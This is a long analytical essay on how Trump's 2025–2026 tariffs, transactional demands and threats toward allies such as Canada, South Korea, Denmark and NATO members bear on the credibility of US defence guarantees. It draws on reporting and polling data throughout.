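Trump began with Canada, a founding member of NATO that runs a joint air-defence command with the United States. In February 2025 he declared an emergency over migration and fentanyl, and invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president regulate foreign transactions in an emergency. A 25 per cent tariff took effect in March, and he raised it to 35 per cent in August. He exempted goods that met the rules of the USMCA, the North American trade agreement he had negotiated in his first term.

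On 2 April 2025 Trump used the same law to impose tariffs on almost every country, saying that the trade deficit was an emergency too. The minimum rate was 10 per cent. Australia got that rate, although it buys more from the United States than it sells there. He announced 20 per cent for the EU, 24 per cent for Japan and 25 per cent for South Korea. A week later, after a sell-off in the bond market, he paused the higher rates and governments began to negotiate.

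The administration imposed tariffs on cars and steel under a different law, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on imports that "threaten to impair" national security. To tax Canadian steel and Japanese cars, it had to classify them as a security threat, even though the United States had promised to defend both countries.

Canada got no deal, but the EU, Japan and South Korea all reached deals in July 2025 that capped US tariffs at 15 per cent on most of their goods, including cars. The EU said it would buy $750 billion of American energy by 2028 and expected its companies to invest another $600 billion in the United States. Japan pledged $550 billion of investment and South Korea $350 billion (Bloomberg, *How Japan and South Korea Plan to Invest $900 Billion in US*, 2026).

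The tariff talks also covered defence. After a call with South Korea's acting president in April 2025, Trump wrote that they had discussed tariffs together with payment for American military protection, and called the method "one stop shopping". The day after the EU deal, the bloc's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defended it as about security and Ukraine as well as trade. The EU has more people than the United States and could have retaliated, but it probably accepted a lopsided deal partly because Europe still needed American weapons and intelligence for Ukraine.

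### The Supreme Court ruling and what came after it

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government had to refund importers, according to ABC News' *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (2026), an Associated Press report. The ruling removed the April 2025 tariffs, which were the main ones allies had made concessions to reduce. The administration has since been replacing them with tariffs under other laws.

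| Period | Legal basis | Rate for allies | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 to February 2026 | IEEPA | Canada up to 35%; EU, Japan and South Korea 15% after their deals | Struck down |
| From 2025 | Section 232, national security | Cars from the EU, Japan and South Korea 15% after their deals | In force |
| February to July 2026 | Section 122, stopgap | 10% | Expired |
| From July 2026 | Section 301, forced labour | 10% to 12.5% | In force |
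| Proposed 25 November 2026 | Section 301, excess capacity | EU, Japan and South Korea capped at 15% in total | Hearing on 25 January 2027 |

Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows a tariff for 150 days. In May 2026 the US Court of International Trade ruled two to one that Trump had exceeded his authority under this law as well, but the tariff stayed in place until it expired on 24 July. That day, the administration imposed tariffs on 60 trading partners under Section 301 of the same act, which permits penalties for unreasonable or discriminatory trade practices. It accused them all of failing to keep out goods made with forced labour. Richard Neal, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles trade, called this justification "too convenient to be taken seriously". The 60 partners supply 99 per cent of American imports, so it seems unlikely that they were chosen because of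 forced labour.

On 25 November 2026, three weeks after Republicans lost both houses of Congress, US trade representative Jamieson Greer proposed the latest tariffs. They would apply to 14 economies that he found had built more factory capacity than demand justified, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, 23 of whose members are in NATO. According to Reuters' *US proposes tariffs over excess production, retains 15% cap* (2026), the headline rates run from 20 to 40 per cent, but the administration would cap them at the levels in its trade deals. For Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the EU and Switzerland, the cap is 15 per cent including ordinary duties. Greer was also investigating Norway, another NATO member, and Mexico, but had not finished either case.

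These tariffs are still a proposal. According to Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026), another Associated Press report, they were expected to take effect in February or March at the earliest. Congress is unlikely to stop them, because Trump can veto a repeal and some Democrats favour some of the tariffs, particularly those on China.

Canada was not on the list, but it fared worse that year than most of the countries on it. After trade talks collapsed in the summer, Trump put a 50 per cent tariff on about $20 billion of Canadian goods, and Canada retaliated. Before the midterm elections, the administration eased the tariff on nine categories of products, according to Almazora.

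### South Korea's deal in detail

South Korea already had a trade agreement with the United States, which Congress approved in 2011 and Trump partly renegotiated in 2018. Under it, most goods traded between the two countries were duty-free. Trump's tariffs of April 2025 overrode that agreement, and Seoul then pledged $350 billion to secure a 15 per cent rate, much worse than the terms it had before.

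The two governments published the terms of the new deal in November 2025, in the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting* (2025). South Korea would invest $150 billion in shipbuilding and $200 billion in other industries. The United States would hold its general tariff at 15 per cent and cut its tariff on Korean cars from 25 per cent to 15. The United States also reaffirmed that it would defend South Korea with all its capabilities, including nuclear weapons. It approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines and supported a process leading to civilian uranium enrichment. The document also contains the promises on defence spending and arms purchases described in the previous section. It lists the investments alongside the American commitment to defend South Korea, but does not make that protection conditional on them.

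The first dispute was over what South Korea had to do to get a lower car tariff, and by when. Korean officials said the condition was *submitting* an investment bill to parliament, according to Bloomberg's *South Korea Submits Special Bill Aimed at Cutting US Car Levies* (2025), and the ruling party submitted it that November. On 26 January 2026, in a post quoted by The Korea Times (2026), Trump announced that he was raising tariffs on cars, lumber, medicines and other goods back to 25 per cent because the legislature had not *enacted* the agreement, "which is their prerogative". That same week, the Pentagon's Elbridge Colby was in Seoul praising South Korea as a model ally.

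About three weeks later, the Supreme Court removed the legal basis for much of that threat. South Korea went ahead anyway, and on 12 March its National Assembly passed the investment act by 226 votes to 8, with 8 abstentions, according to JURIST's *South Korea commits $350 billion to US strategic industries* (2026). The US still had some leverage, because the car tariff rested on Section 232, which the Court had left alone. Seoul also had reason to expect the other tariffs to return in a new form, as they did in July. Reuters' *S. Korea Honors $350 Billion US Investment Pledge Despite Nixing of Tariffs* (2026) therefore overstated the ruling's effect when it judged that the leverage behind the pledge had been nullified.

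The security half of the deal moved more slowly. Formal talks on submarines and enrichment began only in June 2026, and the governments did not hold the second round planned for July. IANS's *South Korean FM urges faster progress in talks with Rubio* (2026), relaying the Korean agency Yonhap, attributed the delay to Washington's preoccupation with the Middle East. In late August, Trump complained on Fox News that Seoul had refused to help in the war with Iran and warned that he would "remember that". *Iran war hinders multiple Korea-US projects* (Yi, 2026) quoted a security think tank researcher who said that under Trump a disagreement in one area could easily affect negotiations in others.

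Ji (2026) reports in *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* that by November, South Korea's National Security Office had acknowledged that delays in the investment projects were holding up the security talks. This acknowledgement deserves some weight, since a government gains little by admitting that its own delays have set back its effort to acquire submarines. Ji notes that the investment and security commitments are not legally conditional on each other but have become linked in practice.

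South Korea's investment in the US did not end the pressure from Washington either. *South Korea confirms first project under $350 billion US investment pact* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2026) reported that Seoul confirmed the project in September despite doubts about whether it would be profitable. The first $2.4 billion went towards a gas-fired power plant in Texas that is meant to supply AI data centres. *Korea begins US investment but trade pressure persists* (Ko, 2026) reported that by early October Trump was pressing South Korea to join a $54 billion gas project in Alaska and had threatened higher tariffs.

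The November proposal would keep tariffs on South Korean goods within the agreed 15 per cent ceiling. The goods already face a forced-labour tariff of up to 12.5 per cent, so the new one would add at most 2.5 points, according to Yonhap's *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026). But the rate could rise to 25 per cent if consultations fail or South Korea does not fulfil its commitments, according to Lee's *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity* (2026). That would be higher than the rate for Japan or the EU (이, 2026, in the newspaper Segye Ilbo). The industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, said that keeping the 15 per cent rate, which South Korea had agreed a year earlier to pay for, would be "more than a good result".

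An American official could say of the same year that South Korea was slow to produce the money it had promised, that Trump threatened to withdraw a concession South Korea had not yet earned, and that the money then arrived. The 25 per cent rate never came back, and the United States never said that its defence of South Korea depended on the investments. The stalled talks concern additions to the alliance, not the treaty itself. All of this is true, so it is too simple to say that the United States broke its word.

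Seoul learned that the American side of the bargain never becomes final. The deal limits South Korea's payments for the $200 billion part to $20 billion a year, so they would take at least ten years and run well into the terms of later presidents. Trump could announce in a single post that he was withdrawing the American concession. Paying in instalments gives South Korea some protection, because it can stop paying if the terms change. An ally that had to give something up all at once, before the United States delivered its part, would not have that protection.

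### Do trade disputes weaken defence promises?

Some past cases support the view, common among people who follow alliances, that allies keep trade and defence separate. In August 1971 Richard Nixon put a 10 per cent surcharge on imports without consulting allies, and lifted it in December once they had agreed to revalue their currencies. In 1987 Ronald Reagan imposed 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese electronics in a dispute over semiconductors. The alliance with Japan survived both, and military cooperation grew closer during the 1980s.

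The administration also seems to have given little weight to alliances when it set the rates proposed in November 2026. Japan gets the same cap as neutral Switzerland. Singapore, which has no defence treaty with the United States, would pay 10 per cent, while Thailand, which has had one since 1954, would pay 18 per cent. The administration seems to treat allies as ordinary trading partners. Allies may find that insulting, but it isn't a sign that the United States would abandon them in a war.

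How much an ally should learn from a reopened trade deal depends on how often a loyal protector would reopen one too. Suppose an ally thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its protector is loyal and would fight for it with 95 per cent probability. Otherwise, the protector treats defence as a deal and would fight with 40 per cent probability. The overall chance of help is then 84 per cent. If both kinds of protector reopen trade deals equally often, the ally learns nothing when its own does so. But if a loyal protector would reopen one 30 per cent of the time and the other kind 90 per cent, the ally should lower its estimate that the protector is loyal to 57 per cent, and its estimate of the chance of help to 71 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the two sides disagree about how often loyal protectors reopen trade deals, and people who cite Nixon and Reagan are saying that they do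 so routinely.

The precedents are limited because Nixon and Reagan used trade measures mainly to win economic concessions. Nixon wanted new exchange rates, and Reagan wanted Japan to open its chip market. Trump has repeatedly used tariffs for defence purposes too, which makes it hard to argue that trade and defence are separate subjects. At the NATO summit in June 2025 he said he would make Spain pay twice as much in a trade deal because it had refused the 5 per cent spending target, though a penalty on one EU member is hard to apply because the EU negotiates trade as a bloc. In January 2026 he threatened several European allies with tariffs over Greenland. Before the Ankara summit his officials were considering tariffs as a penalty for low military spending.

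Trump imposed tariffs on South Korea and Canada even though Congress had approved the Korean trade agreement and the USMCA. This weakens defenders' argument that an ally shouldn't judge Article 5 by the 2025 trade deals because those were fact sheets, not treaties, and never went to the Senate. Tariff policy has also changed too often for allies to plan around. *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that Erica York of the Tax Foundation, a conservative-leaning research group, counted more than 50 changes to American tariffs in Trump's second term.

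The best counterevidence is that the administration has mostly kept to the agreed tariff ceilings. After the Supreme Court ruling, it could have used the new investigations to demand more from everyone, but Greer told CNBC that "we're sticking to" the rates in the deals. An ally could reasonably conclude that a bargain with Trump will roughly hold, as long as it keeps paying and doesn't anger him over something else.

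The tariffs seem to be better evidence of how the United States would treat a new bargain than of whether it would honour an old treaty in a war. Its decision to fight would depend on interests that trade disputes barely affect, such as keeping China from dominating East Asia. A new bargain would be much more like South Korea's investment deal, with conditions, deadlines and a president who can reopen it.

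It is harder to show that tariffs have lowered trust in American protection. The German Marshall Fund's *A Transatlantic Tech Partnership* argues that American coercion of allies over tariffs, NATO and Greenland is eroding trust in the United States and, by extension, in its technology companies. That is a judgement, and it doesn't separate the effect of tariffs from that of the other two disputes. Polls have the same problem, because allies heard about all three within months of each other.

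The Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, surveyed Australians in March 2025, before the April tariffs. Only 36 per cent trusted the United States to act responsibly in the world, 20 points fewer than a year earlier. This fall came before the April tariffs, so they can't have caused it, though the earlier ones on Canada may have contributed. In the same poll, 81 per cent disapproved of Trump's use of tariffs to put pressure on other countries. Yet 80 per cent still considered the alliance important to Australia's security, though people can value an alliance without expecting help from it. To isolate the effect of tariffs, researchers would have to tell a random half of their respondents about a tariff on their country, then ask everyone whether the United States would defend that country.

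## Transactional diplomacy and threats against allies

Spending targets and tariffs are set as numbers, so an ally can work out what it owes. But since 2025 Trump has also asked allies for territory, for help in a war they had no say in starting, and for public support of his foreign policy. Critics call this transactional diplomacy, a term they use loosely and sometimes seem to apply only to Trump's rudeness. Here it means treating each commitment as a deal whose terms stay open to renegotiation, rather than as a standing obligation.

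### How it differs from ordinary bargaining

Allies have always bargained with each other. Since 1991, South Korea and the United States have negotiated every few years over how much Seoul pays towards the cost of American troops in South Korea. In 2019 Trump asked for about $5 billion a year, roughly five times what South Korea was paying, and the existing agreement expired without a replacement. The dispute was over this payment alone, and the defence treaty stayed in force throughout. Seoul agreed to a much smaller increase with the Biden administration in 2021.

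Transactional diplomacy differs from both burden-sharing and breaking a treaty. Burden-sharing concerns who pays for a defence that both sides want, as when Washington asks Belgium to contribute to the alliance's shared defence by buying more air defence systems. A patron can be transactional without breaking a treaty, because the treaties require so little that a president could demand something in return for almost everything beyond the text. A breach may also involve no demand, as when a country is too exhausted to fight when it promised to.

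One of three questions that help tell these apart is whether the patron can reopen the terms after both sides have agreed. Trump did this to South Korea when, within three months of publishing their deal, he threatened to raise tariffs on its goods again.

If protection depends on favours that have nothing to do with common defence, each added condition makes it less certain. An ally with a 90 per cent chance of satisfying the president on each of five unrelated subjects has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of satisfying him on all of them.

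The patron may itself threaten the ally. In a 1985 essay on how states formed, the sociologist Charles Tilly called anyone who creates a danger and then sells protection from it a racketeer.

### Greenland and Canada

Greenland is a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark, a founding member of NATO. Trump has wanted it since at least 2019, and in his second term he said "one way or the other, we're going to have Greenland", according to the Associated Press report *Trump signs US-Denmark-Greenland agreement to bolster Arctic security after prolonged tensions* (ABC News, 2026). In January 2026 several European allies sent small numbers of troops to the island. On 17 January Trump announced a 10 per cent tariff on eight countries, including Denmark, starting in February and rising to 25 per cent in June unless they agreed to let the United States buy Greenland. American share prices fell.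 On 21 January, at Davos, Trump ruled out using force, met Rutte and dropped the tariffs, saying they had the framework of a deal.

Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, warned that an American takeover of Greenland would end the alliance. It would also clearly have breached the North Atlantic Treaty. In Article 1, members promise to refrain from any threat or use of force inconsistent with the purposes of the United Nations, and even a hint of force against a member's territory seems inconsistent with those purposes. The treaty text gives allies much less basis for complaint in their other disputes with Trump.

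The three governments signed a deal on 22 September. Trump had announced it as giving the United States "permanent control over security, and all other needs" (CBS News, *Denmark and Greenland leaders cautiously optimistic after security deal with U.S.*, 2026). The text grants much less. The *Agreement between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* and its partners (2026) reaffirms Denmark's sovereignty and territorial integrity. The United States may expand its one remaining base and open defence areas at two old sites, Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig. It may propose more, but the parties must agree on the details. If they can't agree within 90 days, the dispute goes to deputy ministers and then ministers.

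The United States could have had much of this without threats. Under a 1951 agreement with Denmark, it once had 17 installations and more than 10,000 personnel in Greenland, and it chose to cut them to one base and fewer than 200 people. But it did gain a new agreement that has no end date, would still apply if Greenland became independent, and bars non-NATO installations, according to Großwald's *United States, Denmark and Greenland Sign the 1951 Defence Agreement's Amendment* (2026). An American strategist who worried about an independent Greenland courting Chinese investors could call that a good result.

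Denmark, meanwhile, had sent more troops to Greenland, spent more on Arctic defence and hosted allied exercises there, as Barsoe and Jeppesen (2026) report in *Greenland welcomes US military pact but trust still shaky*. They found that Greenlanders were relieved but still distrustful. Trump gave them some reason for distrust on the day of the signing, when he did not answer questions about whether he had ruled out acquiring the island. If he has not, he can still reopen the settlement that Denmark took these steps to secure.

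Trump has talked more about annexing Canada but done less about it. From late 2024 he repeatedly said that Canada should become the "51st state", and in January 2025 he said he would use economic force, not military force, to bring that about. When Mark Carney, the prime minister, told him in the Oval Office that Canada would never be for sale, Trump replied, "never say never". In May 2025 Trump said Canada could join Golden Dome, his planned missile-defence system, for $61 billion, or for nothing if it gave up its independence.

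Trump never turned this into a formal demand. He did impose tariffs on Canada, but he gave other reasons for them, and it is hard to know how much the talk of annexation was a joke, a bargaining tactic or a wish. A Canadian government can be worried without knowing which it was. For most of the treaty's history, Canadian governments did not have to ask whether the United States accepted the border.

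### The war against Iran

In early 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Washington did not consult its NATO allies first, according to another Associated Press report, Lorne Cook's *US defense review presses NATO allies* (2026). The treaty probably did not require it to. Under Article 4, members consult when one of them thinks its territory, independence or security is under threat, and Iran lies outside the area that Article 5 covers. Iran's location also meant that the allies had no obligation to help.

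The allies' responses varied, according to *'European Hunger Games'*, a Newsweek report by Ellie Cook (2026). In March, Italy stopped American bombers from landing at Sigonella in Sicily after the United States reportedly failed to ask permission. Britain at first allowed only a narrow set of defensive operations from its bases, then also allowed strikes on Iranian missile sites that threatened shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Spain barred aircraft involved in the war from the bases at Rota and Morón and closed its airspace to them. Trump called Spain "terrible" and threatened to cut off trade with it.

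Disputes of this kind are old. Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956 without telling Washington, and Eisenhower used financial pressure to make Britain withdraw. In 1986 France and Spain refused to let American bombers cross their airspace on the way to Libya. Reagan's government was angry, but it did not suggest it might leave France or Spain undefended.

In June 2026, Trump said he could refuse to help countries that had not supported the war in Iran. He had been complaining since the spring. On 9 April, a day after a tense meeting with NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, Trump criticised the alliance again, as Noury (2026) reports in *Trump again chides NATO for failing to back US operations in Iran*. He even mocked Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, who had been among his closest European partners. According to Ya Libnan's *Trump's Iran grudge hangs over NATO summit* (2026),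 he claimed that she had "begged" him for a photograph and posted a meme about her with the caption "Restraining order needed".

At the Ankara summit in July, Trump said he had used the war to test the allies' loyalty, according to Open Magazine's *'I was Testing People'* (2026). If so, the allies learned of the test only after he had judged their response. He may well have come up with this explanation afterwards, but that is hardly more reassuring for a government trying to work out what it must do to keep American protection.

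The Pentagon's Elbridge Colby says help against Iran is not an unrelated favour, because Europe also has an interest in keeping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. He told reporters that American forces "need predictability" when they use European bases. That's a fair point, since the United States pays for bases in Europe partly to reach the Middle East, and New Zealand lost its American guarantee in a quarrel over port visits. But New Zealand had a standing ban, while the Europeans were deciding whether to take part in one war that nobody had consulted them about.

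### The troop review and the questionnaire

Hegseth announced his review of American forces in Europe on 18 June, shortly after calling the allies' inaction on Iran "shameful", according to CBS News' *Hegseth announces review of U.S. forces in Europe* (2026). Kubota, Gramer and colleagues (2026) report in the Wall Street Journal's *Hegseth Prepared a Bombshell Plan to Cut Troops in Europe* that he had planned to announce more cuts immediately, but announced the review instead after Marco Rubio, Trump's national security adviser and secretary of state, and other senior officials saw the plan.

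Over the summer the Pentagon sent each ally a questionnaire. Bayer, Pamuk and Siebold (2026) saw a copy for their Reuters report, *Pentagon official to brief NATO allies as review fuels questions*. Many of the questions dealt with defence spending, strategy and procurement. Others concerned restrictions on American use of bases and airspace, the reasons for them, and whether the ally would lift them. The Pentagon also asked whether each country had publicly opposed rules that favour European arms makers over American ones, and whether it had publicly supported US foreign policy in Europe, the Middle East and the Western Hemisphere.

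The last item is the hardest to connect with the defence of Europe. American policy in the Western Hemisphere in 2026 included the demand for Greenland, so an honest answer from Denmark would have counted against the country. A European diplomat told Reuters that tying bases to political positions looked highly transactional.

The same diplomat said that officials believed Washington already knew the answers. If so, the administration may have asked because it wanted allies to compete, or to put promises in writing. Another possible reason is legal. In 2025 Congress barred the Pentagon from going below 76,000 troops in Europe without consulting allies and analysing the risks. The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026), a Bloomberg report, notes that the administration could use the allies' feedback to argue that it had met those conditions. With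 roughly 80,000 troops there now, even a cut of 5,000 might take the total below 76,000.

By mid-November allies expected an overall cut of 5,000 US troops, mostly from Germany, instead of the 25,000 they had feared. It is unclear whether this includes the 5,000 that Hegseth had already announced for Germany in May. Bloomberg's sources said the cut was smaller because Washington was pleased with the growth in allied defence spending and the Pentagon had realised how much it relied on its forces in Europe to fight in the Middle East. Britain's defence secretary, Wes Streeting, also said that "the US is in Europe because it benefits the US."

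Hegseth was due to give Trump his recommendations on 1 December, but Ellie Cook reported that day that the review was running late and that the Pentagon had published nothing. The decision is Trump's, and officials below him can promise little. A NATO source told Reuters that Trump or Hegseth might overrule Colby "within 20 minutes".

### Could loyalty tests destroy NATO?

Ivo Daalder, who was Barack Obama's ambassador to NATO, argues in *This is How NATO Dies* (2026) that the questionnaire is about loyalty to Trump personally, not burden-sharing. The Pentagon sent it to each capital separately instead of going through NATO. Daalder calls the result a prisoner's dilemma, in which each ally gains by making its own bargain although all of them would be safer if they stuck together. In his view, alliances die when members stop believing that the guarantee is unconditional and start calculating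 their own odds.

Suppose two allies compete for ten units of American troops, and a concession to Washington reduces an ally's payoff by 2. If neither concedes, each gets five units. If only one concedes, it gets nine units and the other gets one.

| | Other ally holds out | Other ally concedes |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold out** | 5 | 1 |
| **You concede** | 9 − 2 = 7 | 5 − 2 = 3 |

Each ally is better off conceding, whatever the other does, so both concede and each ends up with 3 instead of 5. The United States gets the concessions without sending extra troops.

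Some allies have competed to host American soldiers. Poland and Romania have each argued that they are the best place for them, and an official from the region told Ellie Cook that Estonia had been competing with Lithuania, its fellow Baltic state.

The administration describes its aims differently. Colby wrote that the review would advance an alliance rededicated to "clarity, rigor, and readiness", and told reporters in Brussels that he wanted a "more balanced structure". He praised Germany, Poland and the Scandinavian countries for their efforts and said he hoped for more from Britain. In a speech in Manila, which Daalder quotes, he said countries could "no longer take America for granted" in relationships that did not serve American interests. Rutte has said the Pentagon's approach is bringing NATO closer together. One American officer in Europe saw the questionnaire as a chance for allies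 to show off their achievements.

Both allies can gain from making concessions if the number of troops is not fixed. If their concessions persuade Washington to keep sixteen units in Europe instead of ten, each ally gets eight. Subtracting 2 for what it conceded leaves each with 6, compared with 5 before. Bloomberg's report of smaller cuts gives the administration some support on this point, but neither of the reasons in that report was that allies had praised American foreign policy. Spending and useful bases seem to have persuaded Washington, which could have asked for both without the question about public support.

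Daalder overstates the guarantee, which was never unconditional because each member has always decided for itself what help to send. But allies used to assume that the American decision would depend on the attack and on American interests, not on what their prime minister had said about Iran. Trump's threats have weakened that assumption, though a questionnaire by itself seems unlikely to destroy an alliance that survived Suez. The more plausible danger is that allies will gradually put their effort into separate arrangements with Washington and neglect the joint European defence that Colby says he wants.

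### Aid and guarantees for Ukraine

Ukraine is not a treaty ally, and the United States has never promised to fight for it. But its army depended on American weapons and intelligence, so other governments could see how Trump used that kind of dependence.

In February 2025 Trump said he wanted the equivalent of $500 billion in Ukrainian minerals in return for past aid, most of which Congress had given without asking for repayment. On 28 February he and Vice President JD Vance berated President Volodymyr Zelensky in the Oval Office for ingratitude. Three days later Trump halted military aid, including weapons already on their way, and by 5 March the United States had also stopped sharing intelligence. On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States lifted both pauses the same day. Russia did not accept the ceasefire. The minerals agreement of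 30 April set up a joint investment fund and did not require Ukraine to repay past aid.

In a second pause that July, the Pentagon held back air-defence missiles and other munitions for Ukraine because it was worried about American stocks. Trump reversed the decision within days. This pause was not transactional, since nobody had asked Ukraine for anything in return.

These episodes are still disputed. According to Meduza's *Witkoff and Kushner brief the Senate on Russia–Ukraine peace talks* (2026), Trump's envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, told senators on 1 December 2026 that the United States had not stopped sharing intelligence, and Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, sharply disagreed. If the envoys' claim covers March 2025, it contradicts the joint statement of 11 March, in which the United States promised to lift its "pause on intelligence sharing". Another Democrat, Chris Van Hollen,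 said the administration was now holding up interceptors that Ukraine urgently needed. The war with Iran may have run down American supplies, as officials feared in July 2025, or Washington may be withholding the missiles as leverage, as it did with aid in March 2025.

At the same time, the administration is offering Ukraine a guarantee. *Zelensky says U.S. raised territory-for-NATO trade-off* (Percival, 2026) reports that in mid-November American negotiators asked whether Ukraine would withdraw from the part of the Donbas it still holds in return for joining NATO. Trump had ruled out membership in August 2025. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Kushner said in Berlin on 19 November that Trump was ready to take security guarantees through Congress. Kyiv had wanted this for a year. However, *Washington now says it would consider a NATO-style guarantee for Ukraine* (Zoria, 2026)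 reports that Kyiv had yet to see a written commitment, and adds that any guarantee must be unlikely ever to be used.

A vote in Congress would make the promise harder for a later president to abandon. But according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group cited by the Ukrainian site h.ua, Russia would also have to approve the guarantee, and the parties would first have to agree on a security order for post-war Europe. The institute thinks this process could delay protection or prevent it altogether. Kushner said Russia had accepted guarantees modelled on Article 5, but the institute judges that Russia still rejects almost any effective guarantee, including foreign troops in Ukraine.

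The condition about use could simply mean that the guarantee should be strong enough to deter an attack, since every guarantor hopes never to have to fight. But if the condition determines whether a country gets a guarantee at all, it defeats the purpose, because the countries that most need a guarantee are the most likely to call on it. After the briefing on 1 December, senators disagreed about how much they had learned, according to Meduza. Jim Risch, the Republican who chairs the foreign relations committee, said the envoys had answered the questions senators needed to ask. Chris Coons, the Democrat expected to replace him in January, said he had not left with a much more detailed grasp of "exactly what is on the table". *US and Europe work on peace concepts for Moscow* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Kushner hoped to share the ideas with Russia "very soon".

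### Threats carried out and threats dropped

| Threat or penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tariffs on eight countries over Greenland | Dropped after four days |
| Taking Greenland | Replaced by an agreement on bases; Trump has not renounced the idea |
| Making Canada the 51st state | Never went beyond talk |
| Cutting off trade with Spain | No embargo followed |
| Withdrawing troops from Germany | About 5,000, announced in May 2026 |
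| Cutting up to 25,000 troops in Europe | About 5,000 expected; no decision yet |
| Stopping aid and intelligence to Ukraine | Done in March 2025 and reversed within about a week |
| Refusing to defend allies that displease Trump | Untested |

Trump has mostly followed through on threats when he could act by a simple order and the target could not retaliate. He has dropped threats that would have hurt American markets or needed another government's consent. Complying with his demands has not reliably protected allies. Poland spends a larger share of its national income on defence than almost any other ally, yet in May about 4,000 American soldiers due to go there stayed in Texas.

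People who think the doubts are exaggerated can argue from the top half of the table that Trump's conduct is much milder than his talk, and add that he leaves office in January 2029. Jim Himes, a Democrat who will soon chair the House intelligence committee, told a conference in Warsaw in October that under a Democratic president there would be "no threatening of Denmark" and no attacks on Canada, though Americans would keep pushing Europe to do more for its own defence. Weiss (2026) reports the remark in *Europe's Growing Need for Self-Reliance in Defense Will Outlast Trump* and takes it as a reason for Europeans not to wait for the next election.

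The threats Trump dropped offer allies only limited reassurance, because most of them required him to act. To take Greenland, he would have had to send troops or find a seller, and advisers, markets and Congress had a chance to stop him at each step. He could abandon an ally under attack just by delaying. The closest precedent is the pause in aid to Ukraine, which took him three days. Ukraine had no American troops, and their presence in Germany and Poland would make delay much harder there. This is why the number of troops matters more to allies than any declaration about Article 5.

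## How far allied confidence has fallen

Confidence in the United States can mean liking the country, expecting its forces to fight if an ally is attacked, or relying on it for protection. People who like it approve of how it behaves and think it shares their values. Reliance shows in what governments do, such as keeping their own armies small and going without nuclear weapons.

People can dislike the United States and still expect it to defend them. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally*, a Pew Research Center report by Wike, Silver and colleagues (2026), found that 24 per cent of Australians had a favourable view of the United States in the spring of 2026. In a Lowy Institute poll that March, 63 per cent thought the United States would come to Australia's defence (Lyons-Jones, 2026, *Poll 2026*). Many polls measure liking, though headlines often treat the results as forecasts of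 what would happen in a war. An ally deciding what to give up in return for protection has to consider whether it can rely on the United States.

### Opinion in Europe and Canada

In May 2026 the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, polled 19,481 people in 15 countries, all NATO members except Austria and Switzerland. The best-known result, reported in *Home alone* (Kobzová and Zerka, 2026), is that 11 per cent considered the United States an ally, down from 16 per cent six months earlier and 22 per cent in November 2024. Half called it a "necessary partner", and 25 per cent a rival or an adversary.

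The 11 per cent mostly measures how much respondents like the US. They had to pick one label, and TVP World describes the warmest as an ally that shares their interests and values. A Dutch voter who dislikes Trump's values but expects American troops to fight Russia would probably have chosen "necessary partner".

The results also depend on whether respondents can choose more than one label. In April 2025 the Institute for Global Affairs (IGA), part of the consultancy Eurasia Group, offered the same labels to 840 people each in Britain, France and Germany but let them choose several. IGA's *Ruptures and New Realities* (2025) reports that 33 per cent of French respondents chose "ally". Only 14 per cent had done so five months earlier, when ECFR allowed a single answer. Trump had returned to office in between, which should have lowered the later figure. The trend in ECFR's numbers is therefore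 more informative than their level.

ECFR also found that majorities in all 15 countries thought the United States would not support them if they were attacked. Poles were the least doubtful, but only 37 per cent were confident of American help. A YouGov survey of seven countries found less doubt. In Poland, France, Canada and Britain, 41 to 44 per cent thought the United States would help defend them, and 25 to 30 per cent thought it would not. Germans were more pessimistic: 32 per cent thought it would help and 39 per cent thought it would not.

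The two polls disagree less than they seem to. In Poland, they found similar shares of people who expect help, but a majority in ECFR's poll expected none, compared with at most 30 per cent in YouGov's. About three in ten of YouGov's respondents gave neither answer, and ECFR's question may have pushed more such people to choose. Many Europeans probably don't know whether the United States would fight, which is reasonable given how often Trump has changed his answer.

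Expectations seem to have fallen early in Trump's second term. In an IGA survey done just after he announced his tariffs of 2 April 2025, 28 per cent of British, French and German respondents saw the United States as at least a "somewhat reliable" guarantor of European security over the next decade, down 25 points from a year before. An IGA researcher wrote in Lawfare that fewer than one in ten were certain the United States would defend them. The tariff threat over Greenland and the war with Iran came months later, so neither can explain the drop.

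Pew's survey is the widest, covering 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May 2026. It asked whether the United States was a reliable partner to the respondent's country. That question covers trade and other dealings between partners as well as expectations of military help. The table compares the answers with YouGov's figures on whether people expect the United States to help after an attack.

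| Ally | Reliable partner, 2021 | Reliable partner, 2022 | Reliable partner, 2026 | Expect US help if attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 65% | 62% | 27% | 41–44% |
| Sweden | 62% | 83% | 31% | not asked |
| Canada | 68% | 83% | 35% | 41–44% |
| Australia | 63% | 79% | 37% | 57% |
| Germany | 72% | 83% | 39% | 32% |
| Netherlands | 80% | 88% | 41% | not asked |
| United Kingdom | 72% | 82% | 49% | 41–44% |
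| Poland | not asked | 85% | 57% | 41–44% |
| South Korea | 58% | 83% | 57% | not asked |
| Japan | 76% | 76% | 59% | not asked |

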